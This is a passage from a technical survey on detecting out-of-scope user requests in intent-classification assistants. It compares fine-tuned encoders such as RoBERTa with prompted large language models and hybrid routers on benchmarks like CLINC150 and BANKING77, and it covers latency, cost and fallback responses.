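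They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and ToD-BERT (a BERT model further trained on task-oriented dialogues) on five or ten examples of each known intent. The detector rejected requests whose highest softmax probability fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold that maximized the sum of in-scope accuracy and OOS recall on development data, with separate thresholds for near and far requests. RoBERTa generally did best and ALBERT worst, while ToD-BERT's training on dialogues gave it no clear advantage. The table shows RoBERTa's results in per cent, with the near test first and the far test second.

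| Known intents, examples of each | In-scope accuracy | OOS recall | OOS precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 5 | 83.8 / 83.8 | 78.4 / 97.0 | 78.6 / 92.9 |
| Banking, 10 | 76.6 / 89.2 | 86.4 / 95.6 | 72.7 / 95.4 |
| Credit cards, 5 | 64.5 / 81.2 | 86.8 / 96.7 | 63.3 / 91.4 |
| Credit cards, 10 | 81.0 / 87.5 | 83.9 / 94.6 | 75.8 / 94.0 |
| BANKING77-OOS, 5 | 43.0 / 62.1 | 83.1 / 93.9 | 46.3 / 68.7 |
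| BANKING77-OOS, 10 | 59.7 / 70.3 | 79.1 / 94.0 | 55.8 / 73.3 |

The first row gives the cleanest comparison because in-scope accuracy is the same in both tests. The detector accepted 21.6% of the near requests but only 3.0% of the far ones. Precision differs mostly because the test sets contain 350 near requests and 1,000 far ones. Working back from the figures gives about 75 false rejections in each test. With 1,000 near requests, precision would have been about 91%.

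On BANKING77-OOS, recall alone understates the problem. The detector caught 83.1% of the near out-of-scope requests, but its precision of 46.3% implies that it also rejected about half of the 2,000 in-scope requests. Rejecting every request would have given a precision of 35%. Precision was higher on the far set, at 68.7%, and because the near and far sets are almost the same size, set size explains little of the gap.

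Doubling the number of examples barely helped on the banking domain, where near recall rose by 8.0 points but in-scope accuracy fell by 7.2. All these results are somewhat optimistic, because the near thresholds came from development examples of the same hidden intents, and a team preparing to launch an assistant may not have such examples.

### Shared words

On near requests, RoBERTa tended to confuse each hidden intent with one or two particular known ones, even after training on all the available examples. Zhang and colleagues suspected that shared words caused these errors, so they took the three most confused pairs of banking intents and found the five content words each pair shared most often. For bill due dates and bill balances, these were "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due". They then replaced those words with the placeholder RoBERTa had learned to fill in during pre-training.

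Most of the confused pairs remained confused after words in the requests were masked. For example, RoBERTa still assigned "i [blank] to [blank] what day i [blank] to [blank] my water [blank]" to the bill-balance intent with a confidence of 0.84.

The model can therefore make the error without those five words, but the test does not rule out other cues in the wording. "My water" still suggests a bill, and few of the ten known intents concern bills. A sentence full of blanks is also unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, so part of the 0.84 may reflect how the classifier handles unusual input. In another example, masking turned a request about improving a credit score into "i'd [blank] to make my [blank] [blank] better". RoBERTa assigned it to the intent for changing a credit limit, with a confidence of 0.86. Removing the words "credit" and "score" seems to have changed the predicted intent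 but left the confidence high.

Shared words do make detection harder in other tests. For instance, BERT's AUROC on BANKING77 fell from 96% to 81% with hard negatives that GPT-3.5 wrote around an intent's frequent words. Qian and colleagues describe a similar problem on IBM's platform. A shop's assistant has "galaxy" listed as a synonym for "cell phone", and it receives one message about gas, dust and stars and another asking for the latest Galaxy model. Neither matches a supported intent. A detector can learn such product names from a training example that lists every synonym, but Qian and colleagues warn that this method ignores context.

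### Distinctions that training never needed

Fine-tuning rewards a classifier only for telling known intents apart. The gradient of the softmax loss *L* for the weight that connects feature *j* of the embedding to intent *k* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{kj}} = (p_k - y_k)\,h_j$$

where *y<sub>k</sub>* is 1 for the correct intent and 0 for the others. Suppose feature *j* is active only when a request asks for a date, and no training request does. Then *h<sub>j</sub>* is always zero and this loss never changes the weight. The classifier has learned nothing about whether "what day" counts for or against a balance request, so the rest of the sentence decides. Features in a real encoder are never this clean, but the example shows why high accuracy on known intents doesn't guarantee that a model can recognize a new one nearby.

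Zeng, He and colleagues (2021) similarly object in *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the ordinary loss does not explicitly set margins between intents. Contrastive training can create these margins, but *Watch the Neighbors* (2022) argues that pulling all of an intent's examples together squeezes them into a narrow area and loses the variety within the intent.

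Two studies of RoBERTa found that the encoder did worse on near texts without fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning does not fail on near requests mainly because it discards useful features. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared a far test, with newsgroup posts as the known data and CLINC150 as OOS, with a near test that held out some categories of news. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested unseen classes of news and user requests, as well as texts from a new source with the same labels, such as long film reviews after training on short ones. The table gives FPR@95 for nearest-neighbour distance, with in-scope texts as the positive class.

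| Test | Pre-trained features (%) | Fine-tuned features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues, different dataset | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| Uppaal and colleagues, hidden news categories | 84.5 | 46.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, new source | 28.7 | 81.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, unseen classes | 63.9 | 32.8 |

Fine-tuning makes inputs from a new source harder to detect but inputs from unseen classes easier to detect. Chen and colleagues found that it gradually erases information about sentence length and word order, which helps identify new sources. When they used a training schedule that preserved more of the original features, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR@95 fell from 81.0% to 60.3% for new sources but rose from 33.9% to 41.6% for unseen classes.

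Fine-tuning adds more information about neighbouring classes than it removes. The remaining errors may still involve distinctions that the model never needed in order to tell the known intents apart, but neither study tests this directly. Some of Chen and colleagues' unseen classes are also fairly far from the known ones.

### Confidence that grows with training

RoBERTa's confidence on out-of-scope requests close to known intents was higher after training on all the examples than after training on five per intent. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. Overconfidence would explain why a threshold that suits a small training set can fail after developers add more examples.

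In Zhang and colleagues' plots, the scores of in-scope requests overlap with those of out-of-scope requests close to known intents, so any threshold misclassifies some requests. This overlap is a more serious problem than higher confidence on the near requests, which a higher threshold can offset if in-scope scores rise by more. Softmax contributes to the overlap because a question about a due date can score high just by fitting the bill-balance intent much better than the other nine.

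### Boundaries that nobody settled

Some near OOS requests are hard because the line between the intents is unclear to people too. The random split in BANKING77-OOS hid "card delivery estimate" but kept "card arrival", and both intents include the same question about how long a new card takes. The hidden intent supplies 40 of the 1,080 near requests, so this overlap affects at most 3.7% of them. It can't explain most of the errors, though other overlapping pairs could add to its effect.

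A test on news stories shows the same problem. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, trained a detector on business stories and treated science and technology stories as OOS, then examined the OOS stories it accepted most confidently. Most were about the earnings or finances of technology companies, such as a report of higher profits at Intel. When they swapped the two categories, the detector accepted business stories about software and telephone networks. The dataset gives each story one label, although many of these stories fit both. Because they examined only the most confident errors, they can't say what share of all errors comes from this overlap.

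Companies' own data have the same fault. Qian and colleagues report that their customers' intents overlap because the business tasks behind them do, and that most of the people who design the assistants are not machine-learning experts. On the three HINT3 datasets, where annotators had often disagreed about the intents, Qian and colleagues' detector rejected 54.9% of the OOS requests, compared with 79.3% across all their datasets. HINT3's small, unbalanced training sets probably also contributed to the lower rate.

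### When is the water bill due?

A team can vary a request's wording and the intent's definition separately to tell a model's mistake from an unclear boundary. Suppose an assistant has a bill-balance intent but no due-date intent. The table gives the right response to four invented requests under a narrow and a broad definition of the bill-balance intent.

| Request | "Says how much the customer owes on a bill" | "Answers questions about a bill's amount or due date" |
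|---|---|---|
| How much is my water bill? | Accept | Accept |
| When is my water bill due? | Reject | Accept |
| What day does the water company want its money? | Reject | Accept |
| Do I owe the water company anything this week? | Unclear | Accept |

As in the example of the two banks, a classifier that learns only from example utterances gives the same answers under both definitions, so its answer to the second request must be wrong under one of them.

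Under the narrow definition, the errors give some clues about their cause. If the classifier accepts the second request but rejects the third, shared words probably explain the error. If it accepts both, it probably isn't using the difference between an amount and a date. If a version trained on five examples rejects both and a fully trained version accepts both at the same threshold, the increase in confidence is at least part of the problem.

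The team should test the fourth request differently, first asking several people to label it under the narrow definition. If they disagree, the team can't fairly count either response as a model error. Adding "including amounts due by a given date" to the definition might resolve the disagreement, and the team could then score the classifier. Li and colleagues also varied the intent boundary and the wording separately in their tests of SCOPE.

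By this standard, RoBERTa's answer to the masked water-bill question was a model error. CLINC150 has separate intents for balances and due dates, which people can easily tell apart, and the masked question still contained "what day". The two card-delivery questions fail this standard because a careful reader would have no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other.

### Negated and implied requests

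A user can also name an intent to rule it out. "I don't want to transfer money" shares nearly all its words with a transfer request, but an assistant that treated it as one would do the opposite of what the user asked. Such messages are common after an assistant has misunderstood someone. Other users only hint at what they want, often because they don't know what the assistant can do.

In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested four encoders on negated and implied versions of requests, which they generated with language models for the intents in BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64. Human annotators found that 52 of 59 implied requests conveyed the intended meaning, but 9 of 59 negated ones still conveyed the intent they were supposed to deny.

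In one test, an encoder passes if it places a request closer to another request with the same intent than to its own negation. For example, "I want to order a pizza" should be closer to "I need pizza" than to "I don't want to order pizza". None of the encoders passed more than 24.0% of the time, although guessing would give 50%. When the request with the same intent was only implied, as in "I am really hungry", none passed more than 3.9% of the time.

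The encoders do register negation, however. Instructor-large, the strongest of the four overall, placed negated requests closer to a negated form of the intent's name than to the name itself 87.4% of the time. Negation seems to affect its embeddings less than the subject and wording do, so a detector based on overall distance can miss the negation.

Distance-based detectors may wrongly accept negated requests, which lie close to the training examples, and wrongly reject implied requests, which lie farther away. Tightening the boundary to exclude more negated requests would also exclude more implied ones. Implied requests are already hard to classify. With ten examples per intent, instructor-large chose the right intent for 86.2% of the original requests but only 34.3% of the implied ones. Some of its answers may have been wrongly counted as errors, since a hint can fit several intents.

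*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to encoders learning what a word means from the words around it, since opposites often appear in similar contexts. Newer models have not solved it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings still fail a simple comparison involving negation.

### Whether newer embeddings close the gap

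Larger language models generally provide better embeddings for OOS detection. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) measured each request's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of all in-scope requests, without using intent labels. On CLINC150, AUROC rose from 79.1% with BERT to 90.3% with the larger Qwen3-4B. A more elaborate detector reached 90.0% with Qwen3-4B, so the embedding mattered more than the detector. But the test used CLINC150's own OOS requests, which include few that are close to any one intent.

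Shaheen and Mendelson's detector breaks the internal state of Google's Gemma 2 models into features that people can interpret, and learns which features tend to follow one another from layer to layer on in-scope text. With the 2-billion-parameter model, AUROC was between 91.7% and 98.5% in four far tests but only 73.9% on CLINC150. The 9-billion-parameter model raised AUROC on CLINC150 to 83.6% but lowered it on SNIPS from 97.0% to 90.0%. They suggest that the features are too coarse for CLINC150's 150 specific intents, so different intents activate many of the same ones.

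Some researchers call CLINC150's out-of-scope set "near" because its queries resemble the in-scope requests in style, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat the same queries as far from banking. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) uses a stricter test, holding out half the intents within CLINC150's banking or travel domain. The best AUROC from an unmodified 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model was 90.5% on banking and 94.2% on travel. The 30-billion-parameter version's best on travel was slightly lower, at 92.8%.

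Zhang and colleagues compared near and far requests for the same set of known intents. Neither 2026 study does this, so the two studies show that embeddings have improved, but not that the gap between near and far requests has closed.

### Matching remedies to causes

Hard negatives help with shared words by showing the classifier that a familiar word can appear in an unsupported request. Qian and colleagues caution that synthetic examples may also teach it spurious patterns. Zhang, Singh and colleagues used generated examples to train the encoder itself, pulling requests towards others with the same intent and away from similar-looking ones with a different meaning. This raised instructor-large's score on the pizza test from 23.4% to 51.1%, but its accuracy on implied requests rose only from 34.1% to 37.2%. Leaving out the generated examples that shared the request's intent raised the pizza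 score slightly further but made the encoder worse at grouping ordinary requests by intent.

Other methods are designed to preserve information that fine-tuning discards. *DROID* combines a general encoder with one adapted to the assistant's subject area. Chen and colleagues combine distances from a pre-trained and a fine-tuned model, which lowered FPR@95 by an average of 8.1 points compared with the best earlier method. But their results suggest that pre-trained features mainly help with new sources, so this approach is less suited to near requests. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tried two contrastive training methods, which should help by separating the known intents more clearly, but saw no promising improvement on either near or far requests.

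Recalibrating confidence scores can correct a threshold that has become too permissive, but it can't separate requests whose scores overlap. Den Hengst and colleagues treat ambiguity separately from out-of-scope detection, and their clarifying questions suit requests like the fourth one about the water bill.

Labelled examples of unsupported requests make the largest difference in these results. Qian and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra class for unsupported topics, then tested it on new requests about those same topics. It rejected 92.8% of these requests, which were close to the known intents, but only 32.7% of far ones, although near requests are usually harder to reject. The two averages cover somewhat different datasets, but that probably does not explain so large a gap. The examples helped the classifier recognize new requests about the same topics but gave it little help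 with topics they did not cover.

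## Large language models as detectors of out-of-scope requests

Developers cannot label examples of every unsupported topic in advance, but a large language model has been trained on text about most things people ask for. Developers can therefore describe the supported intents to the model and ask it whether a request fits any of them.

### What goes into the prompt

The table shows the parts of an invented prompt for the three-intent bank assistant. A full version would also name and define the transfer and lost-card intents and give examples of each.

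| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide which supported intent the customer's message expresses. |
| Intent name | check_balance |
| Definition (optional) | The customer wants to know how much money is in an account now. |
| Examples (optional) | "what's my balance", "how much have I got left" |
| "None" option | If the message fits no intent on the list, answer "none". |
| Output format | Answer with one name from the list, or "none". |
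| Message | will it rain in Leeds tomorrow |

Researchers call a prompt without examples zero-shot and one with examples few-shot. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) put the examples in brackets after each intent's name. Sali and Toraman put them in each tool's description. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, a language model wrote the definitions from the training examples, and a search step added the examples most similar to the incoming request.

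Prompt writers can easily leave out the "none" option. *TRACER* (2026) lists all 150 CLINC150 intents in its prompts and instructs Claude Sonnet 4.6 to pick "exactly one of these", which makes the model a closed-set classifier. The model still occasionally answered with labels that weren't on the list, and it invented seven of them, including "pause_music". Tool calling with a fallback tool is one way to avoid such answers.

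### Changing the list without retraining

A trained classifier has a row of weights for each intent, so adding an intent requires collecting examples and training a new row. A prompted model takes the list of intents as part of its input, so a developer can add an intent for a new savings product by writing a line of text, without changing the weights.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, divided CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps. They trained RoBERTa on app A's 75 intents. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no training examples, only the list of intents for the app it was handling. RoBERTa labelled 96.8% of app A's requests correctly and none of app B's, while Claude scored 94.3% on app A and 93.9% on app B.

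RoBERTa scored zero because it had no output for any of app B's intents. A nearest-neighbour classifier could have handled app B by storing a few examples of each intent. Rodrigues and Vas tried one on the whole of CLINC150 with five examples per intent, and its accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 88.5% for Claude with no examples. The swap test also didn't measure rejection, since Claude always had the list that matched the requests.

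### Early results with ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues tested an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, giving it only the intent names. With half of BANKING77's intents known, it rejected 22% of out-of-scope requests, while UniNL, a trained detector that scores requests by their nearest neighbours, rejected 78%. On CLINC150, GPT-3.5 rejected 37% and UniNL 80%.

They also varied the number of known intents while keeping 20 hidden ones. The table gives OOS recall in per cent.

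| Known intents | ChatGPT, names only | ChatGPT, five examples per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 79.5 | 89.1 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 32.8 | 77.3 |

With a short list of 40 intents, examples raised in-scope accuracy from 67% to 87% but left OOS recall almost unchanged. A stronger model had a similar effect. With 20 known intents and no examples, GPT-4 classified 87.5% of in-scope requests correctly, compared with ChatGPT's 74.8%, but its OOS recall was only one point higher.

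When Wang and colleagues listed all 150 CLINC150 intents, ChatGPT answered about 8% of the test queries with a label that was neither on the list nor "unknown". For a question about prime numbers, it answered "math". The researchers counted these answers as failures, but a developer could treat any label not on the list as a rejection, which would have been correct for the prime-number question.

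### A classifier proposes and a language model verifies

GPT-4o did much better. Sali and Toraman treated half the intents as known and gave the model only their names. It detected 66.0% of out-of-scope requests on BANKING77 and 82.9% on CLINC150. Adding ten examples per intent raised F1 on BANKING77's known intents from 77.2% to 90.6%, but lowered out-of-scope recall to 54.9%. On CLINC150, the examples improved both known-intent F1 and out-of-scope recall.

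BANKING77's overlapping labels may explain some of that loss, because examples of a known intent such as "card arrival" make the model more likely to accept requests from a hidden intent with nearly the same meaning.

Sali and Toraman also built a hybrid that splits the work. A small classifier, trained on the known intents, picks the most likely one. GPT-4o then receives the request, the name of that intent and up to 45 examples of it, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the request belongs there. A "no" means rejection. They tried three prompts for this check:

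- The balanced prompt asks for a match in meaning and allows for different wording.
- The OOS-focused prompt stresses small differences that might indicate another intent.
- The contrastive prompt adds examples from the classifier's second and third choices as things the intent does not cover.

The table compares them with the earlier methods, in per cent.

| Method | BANKING77: in-scope F1 | BANKING77: OOS recall | CLINC150: in-scope F1 | CLINC150: OOS recall |
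|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with threshold | 92.7 | 42.5 | 95.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, names only | 77.2 | 66.0 | 88.5 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 90.6 | 54.9 | 94.8 | 87.1 |
| Hybrid, balanced | 93.0 | 62.7 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Hybrid, OOS-focused | 89.7 | 84.0 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| Hybrid, contrastive | 93.3 | 70.7 | 95.5 | 96.4 |

The check is easier than choosing from a long list, which probably explains why weaker models benefited most. On CLINC150, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B rejected about 55% of out-of-scope requests when given only intent names. As verifiers with the balanced prompt, they rejected 96.5% and 95.1%, close to GPT-4o's rate.

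However, the hybrid cannot correct the classifier's choice. If the classifier picks the wrong known intent, GPT-4o can only approve the mistake or reject a request that the assistant supports. The hybrid also calls the language model for every request, although each prompt is short.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 against a trained classifier

Rodrigues and Vas compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with RoBERTa on CLINC150's original out-of-scope queries. RoBERTa was trained on 15,000 in-scope queries and, as an extra class, 250 out-of-scope ones. Claude was given only the intent names and an out-of-scope option. Claude rejected 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, but RoBERTa was more accurate on in-scope queries, at 96.0% against 89.2%.

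Claude's OOS recall was higher partly because it rejected queries more readily. Its OOS F1 score was 85.0% and RoBERTa's was 73.0%, which implies that Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope queries and RoBERTa only about 10. RoBERTa could have caught more OOS queries by rejecting more readily, but Rodrigues and Vas tested each model at only one setting.

Over the whole test set, Claude answered 88.5% of queries correctly and RoBERTa 89.1%. The scores are this close because 18% of the test queries are OOS. With 5% OOS traffic, the same error rates would give Claude 89.0% and RoBERTa 94.1%. Claude is more accurate only when OOS requests exceed about 20% of the traffic. If only wrong actions counted as errors, and not unnecessary fallbacks, that threshold would be about 11%.

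### How broad and how many intents

*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* tested the effect of list design. The researchers wrote 20 narrow shopping intents, such as asking for laptops under a given price, and combined up to five at a time, at random, to make broader ones. They then gave the models lists of one to five intents.

Broader intents and longer intent lists each made the language models worse at separating OOS requests from in-scope ones, and the decline was larger than for a small trained classifier. In-scope accuracy hardly changed as the intents became broader, so a team that monitored only in-scope accuracy would miss the decline in OOS detection. The comparison with the classifier is imperfect because the classifier gave a graded score, while the language models only accepted or rejected each request. The language models' AUROC is therefore just the average of OOS recall and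 the share of in-scope requests accepted.

The paper recommends narrow intents and short lists, but these aims conflict because splitting a broad intent into narrow ones makes the list longer. GPT-4o was less sensitive to list length than ChatGPT, but still affected by it. When Sali and Toraman increased the number of known CLINC150 intents from 37 to 112, GPT-4o's OOS recall fell from 87.4% to 78.7% in the zero-shot setting and from 91.0% to 78.1% with ten examples per intent. Their balanced hybrid lost only three points.

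Developers could instead keep a long list of intents and show the model only the most relevant ones. Sali and Toraman used embeddings to find the five intents closest to each request. This lowered OOS recall on all six of their datasets, by up to 8 points, when the model saw only the intents' names, but raised it on all six, by up to 12 points, when the model saw ten examples per intent. This may be because five similar names make a match look likely, while examples show how each intent differs from the request. The experiment does not test this explanation.

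### Sending only uncertain requests to the model

A router can save time by letting a small classifier handle the easy requests. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, the classifier processes each request several times with dropout on. If its predictions differ, the router sends the request to a language model. With ten runs, average F1 across six datasets was 69.6%, compared with 73.6% for sending everything to Claude 3 Haiku, and average response time fell by 57%.

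Zaera and colleagues measure uncertainty by the error in reconstructing a request's embedding from a small set of typical training embeddings. If the error exceeds a threshold, they give Llama 3.1 8B definitions of the classifier's top three intents, and it chooses one of them or labels the request out of scope.

They fine-tuned Llama for this choice without any real OOS requests. Each training utterance appears once with the classifier's top candidates, labeled with its correct intent, and once with three wrong intents, labeled OOS. This teaches the model that all the options can be wrong. On data from their deployed system, the untuned model's F1 fell from 83.1% to 74.8% as they routed more requests to it. The fine-tuned model's F1 stayed between 85.0% and 85.7%, so sending it every request brought no benefit.

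The router limits what the language model can catch. On the Curekart data from HINT3, it sent between 70% and 96% of OOS requests to Llama, depending on the threshold. At the threshold that sent 70%, the other 30% received a known intent regardless of how good Llama was. Near OOS requests are a particular risk because classifiers can be confident about them. A router based on confidence might never pass on an error like RoBERTa's answer to the masked water-bill question.

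Combining language models with few-shot classifiers still makes sense, because each catches some requests that the other misses. *Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026) compared the majority vote of four open language models with that of three few-shot classifiers. Of the requests with hidden intents, both votes correctly rejected 19%, only the language models' vote 23%, only the classifiers' vote 19%, and neither 39%. Rejecting a request whenever either vote rejected it would have raised OOS recall from the language models' 42% to 61%, but it would also have rejected every in-scope request that either vote wrongly rejected.

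### Conversations between several people

*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* covers a harder setting, in which three or more people talk and an utterance may depend on earlier ones. It uses dialogue from TV shows, with 30 intents, and conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot, with eight intents. DeepSeek-R1 70B had an out-of-scope F1 of about 35% on each dataset, while Llama 3 70B had 12% on the TV dialogue and 6% on the hospital conversations.

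Human annotators given ten examples per intent reached an OOS F1 of only 63% on the TV dialogue, and many of its utterances fit more than one intent. BERT scored 49%, higher than every language model, mostly because it rejected too many utterances. It classified only 10.5% of in-scope utterances correctly.

The paper also tests a router that passes the LLM a shortened list of intents. It keeps BERT's most probable intents until their probabilities add up to 85%, which removed about 80% of the TV intents and half of the hospital ones. The correct intent stayed on the list slightly more than 90% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, shortening the list raised OOS F1 from 33% to 45% on the hospital data but only from 28% to 29% on the TV data, still below the 35% the model scored on the TV data without any routing.

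### Results with 2026 models

In *ZeroPoint*, Marín (2026) gave six commercial models a "None of these" option on tests unlikely to be in their training data. Each test has 300 cases, half of which have a correct option. A general test mixes everyday requests with support tickets. In two other tests, the model must send a ticket to the right queue. To create cases without a correct option, one of these two tests removes the ticket's own queue from the list, which makes the ticket a near OOS request, and the other uses film reviews and newsgroup posts instead of tickets.

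The first three columns of figures give the percentage of all decisions that were correct. The last column gives the percentage of near OOS tickets that the model sent to a wrong queue with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

| Model | General test | Ticket's queue removed | Unrelated text | Confident errors on near OOS tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.7 | 16.0 | 66.3 | 2.0 |
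| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7 | 17.3 | 67.7 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7 | 18.7 | 69.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.3 | 20.3 | 62.3 | 52.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 92.7 | 19.0 | 65.0 | 61.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.0 | 21.0 | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| ZeroPoint | 76.7 | 22.3 | 61.7 | 18.7 |

The models do well on the general test, which Marín wrote with the help of a language model, but very badly when the ticket's own queue is missing. GPT-6.1 Sol's 21.0% amounts to 63 correct decisions, so it rejected at most 63 (42%) of the 150 near OOS tickets. The other commercial models made fewer correct decisions, so none can have rejected more than that.

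Poorly defined queues may explain much of this. If Opus 5.5 rejected every film review and newsgroup post, its 69.7% score on that test means it chose the right queue for only 39% of the real tickets. A model that can't tell which of the listed queues a ticket belongs in has little basis for deciding that the right queue is missing.

The Claude and GPT models also fail differently. Opus 5.5 sent most near OOS tickets to a wrong queue, but almost never with high stated confidence. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would therefore stop nearly all of these errors, though it would also reject some correct choices. The same threshold would let through most of Sol's errors.

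ZeroPoint, Marín's own system, is an 89-megabyte encoder that also takes the list of options as input, so changing the list doesn't require a large language model. It gives each option *i* a depth *a<sub>i</sub>*, which is higher for a better fit. The probability that no option fits is

$$P(\text{none}) = \frac{e^b}{e^b + \sum_i \left(e^{a_i/T} - 1\right)}$$

where training sets the constants *b* and *T*. An option with a depth of zero adds nothing to the sum, so irrelevant options should not make "none" less likely. In practice, the depths never reach exactly zero, and many slightly plausible options can still outweigh "none".

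Marín removed the correct option from 30% of the training lists, much as Zaera and colleagues paired utterances with wrong intents. In an ablation, most of the benefit came from these altered lists. An ordinary learned "none" class trained on the same lists made as many correct decisions as the fixed zero.

### Public test sets

CLINC150 and BANKING77 have been public since 2019 and 2020, so later language models may have trained on their queries and labels. Grote and colleagues list this as a limitation of their results. Memorized labels could help a model even with intents left out of the list it is given. For example, a model that associates "when is my water bill due" with CLINC150's due-date intent could detect that this intent is missing from the list.

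Three of Sali and Toraman's six datasets are private, so their results allow a rough comparison between public and private data. Zero-shot GPT-4o scored higher OOS F1 than the threshold classifier on the public datasets BANKING77 and CLINC150, by 10.5 and 14.1 points. On the private banking, insurance and telecommunications datasets, the differences were −1.6, +0.9 and +6.3 points.

Contamination would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. The private datasets have only five to ten training examples per intent, and the threshold classifier rejected far more requests there, with an OOS recall of at least 81.7%. Sali and Toraman also suspect that some of the private intent names are noisy. A cleaner test would compare results on the old requests with results on new ones written by people for the same public intents.

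*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* reduced one form of the problem by replacing intent names with random codes, so that a model could not rely on familiar labels, although it might still recognize a query. On the paper's six sets of real requests, the seven language models' average recall for out-of-scope requests ranged from 25% to 64%. A small classifier averaged 49% after training on altered requests, such as "looking for a gaming laptop" with the last two words removed or scrambled. On questions from a shopping forum, the best language model caught only 15 of 56 out-of-scope requests.

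### Names that do not settle the boundary

A prompted model depends on the words that describe each intent. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, the most common error for 21 of 41 models on one dataset was confusing "play music" with "music query". The models came from many developers, so the intent names are a more likely cause than a fault in any one model. On ATIS, Claude scored 84.1% against RoBERTa's 95.9%. Rodrigues and Vas attribute part of Claude's poor result to compound labels such as "flight+airfare". Claude often returned a sensible combination that was not an official label.

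Definitions should help most with near OOS requests, because they can settle cases that the examples leave open. The two banks in the earlier example could define "check balance" differently, with only one including pending payments. A language model could then treat the same question about pending payments as in scope at one bank and out of scope at the other.

The studies here did not test that advantage. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, a model wrote the definitions from the training examples, and Zaera and colleagues produced theirs the same way for the public datasets. Such definitions may be clearer than an intent's name, but they can't include a decision that only the developers know.

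### Wording as a hidden threshold

The wording of a prompt affects how readily a model rejects requests. Wang and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt with Llama 2 70B, and OOS recall ranged from 28% to 49%. Putting the utterance before the instructions lowered recall by 16 points, and asking for a reason before the answer lowered it by 7.

Grote and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between two kinds of prompt. Prompts that asked for the request's class and told the model to answer "unknown" if unsure gave better precision, while prompts that asked directly whether the request was an outlier gave better recall. Similarly, on BANKING77, Sali and Toraman's OOS-focused prompt rejected 21 percentage points more of the OOS requests than the balanced prompt did, but its in-scope F1 was 3 points lower.

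Choosing a prompt therefore partly means choosing a threshold, and developers need labelled OOS requests to do it well. They cannot adjust a prompt's wording in small steps along a scale, as they can a numerical threshold. The effective threshold may also shift when they change the model or add intents.

Small deployment details can matter as much as the wording. The 41-model comparison limited each model to 20 tokens of output, and one small reasoning model scored zero on a dataset because it used all 20 before giving an answer. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 11.7 points for the best model on that dataset but by only 1.3 points for a closely related model.

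### Delay and cost

In Rodrigues and Vas's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 took a median of 981 milliseconds per request, about 400 times as long as RoBERTa's 2.4 milliseconds. They treat 500 milliseconds as the limit for natural conversation, so users of a voice assistant would notice the delay. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests, or $12.50 a day for an assistant that handles 50,000 requests a day. At that volume, many businesses would find the delay a bigger obstacle than the price.

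Stronger models take longer. Marín measured median times of 2.1 seconds for Opus 5.5 and 2.3 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 42 milliseconds for ZeroPoint on an ordinary processor. Examples also lengthen the prompt. Sali and Toraman's longest CLINC150 prompts included 45 examples of each of 75 known intents, or 3,375 utterances to classify one request.

Routing saves less when many requests are OOS. About 70% of the requests in HINT3's Powerplay11 data are OOS, and Zaera and colleagues' router sent at least 79% of those to the language model. More than half of all requests therefore went to the slower model, even before counting in-scope requests that were difficult for the classifier.

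## What a system should do after rejecting a request

Many assistants respond to every rejected message with the same fallback, such as "Sorry, I didn't understand. Please rephrase that." Rephrasing may help if the speech recognizer garbled the user's words. But if a bank customer clearly asked for something the bank doesn't offer, the rephrased request will fail too.

A system should reject requests more readily when its fallback is better. Chow's rule sets a higher confidence threshold when rejections do less harm, so an assistant whose fallback usually gets people to the right place can reject any request it is not fairly sure about.

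### Matching the response to the cause

Six responses cover most rejections, and each suits a different cause. A system can check for the causes in this order:

1. If the message may report an emergency, or the user asks for a person, hand the conversation to a human agent.
2. If the words were probably not meant for the assistant, stay silent.
3. If part of the message is missing or too garbled to guess, ask the user to repeat it.
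4. If the message resembles a few known intents, offer those intents along with "none of these".
5. If the goal is clear but no known intent covers it, explain the limit and tell the user where else to go.
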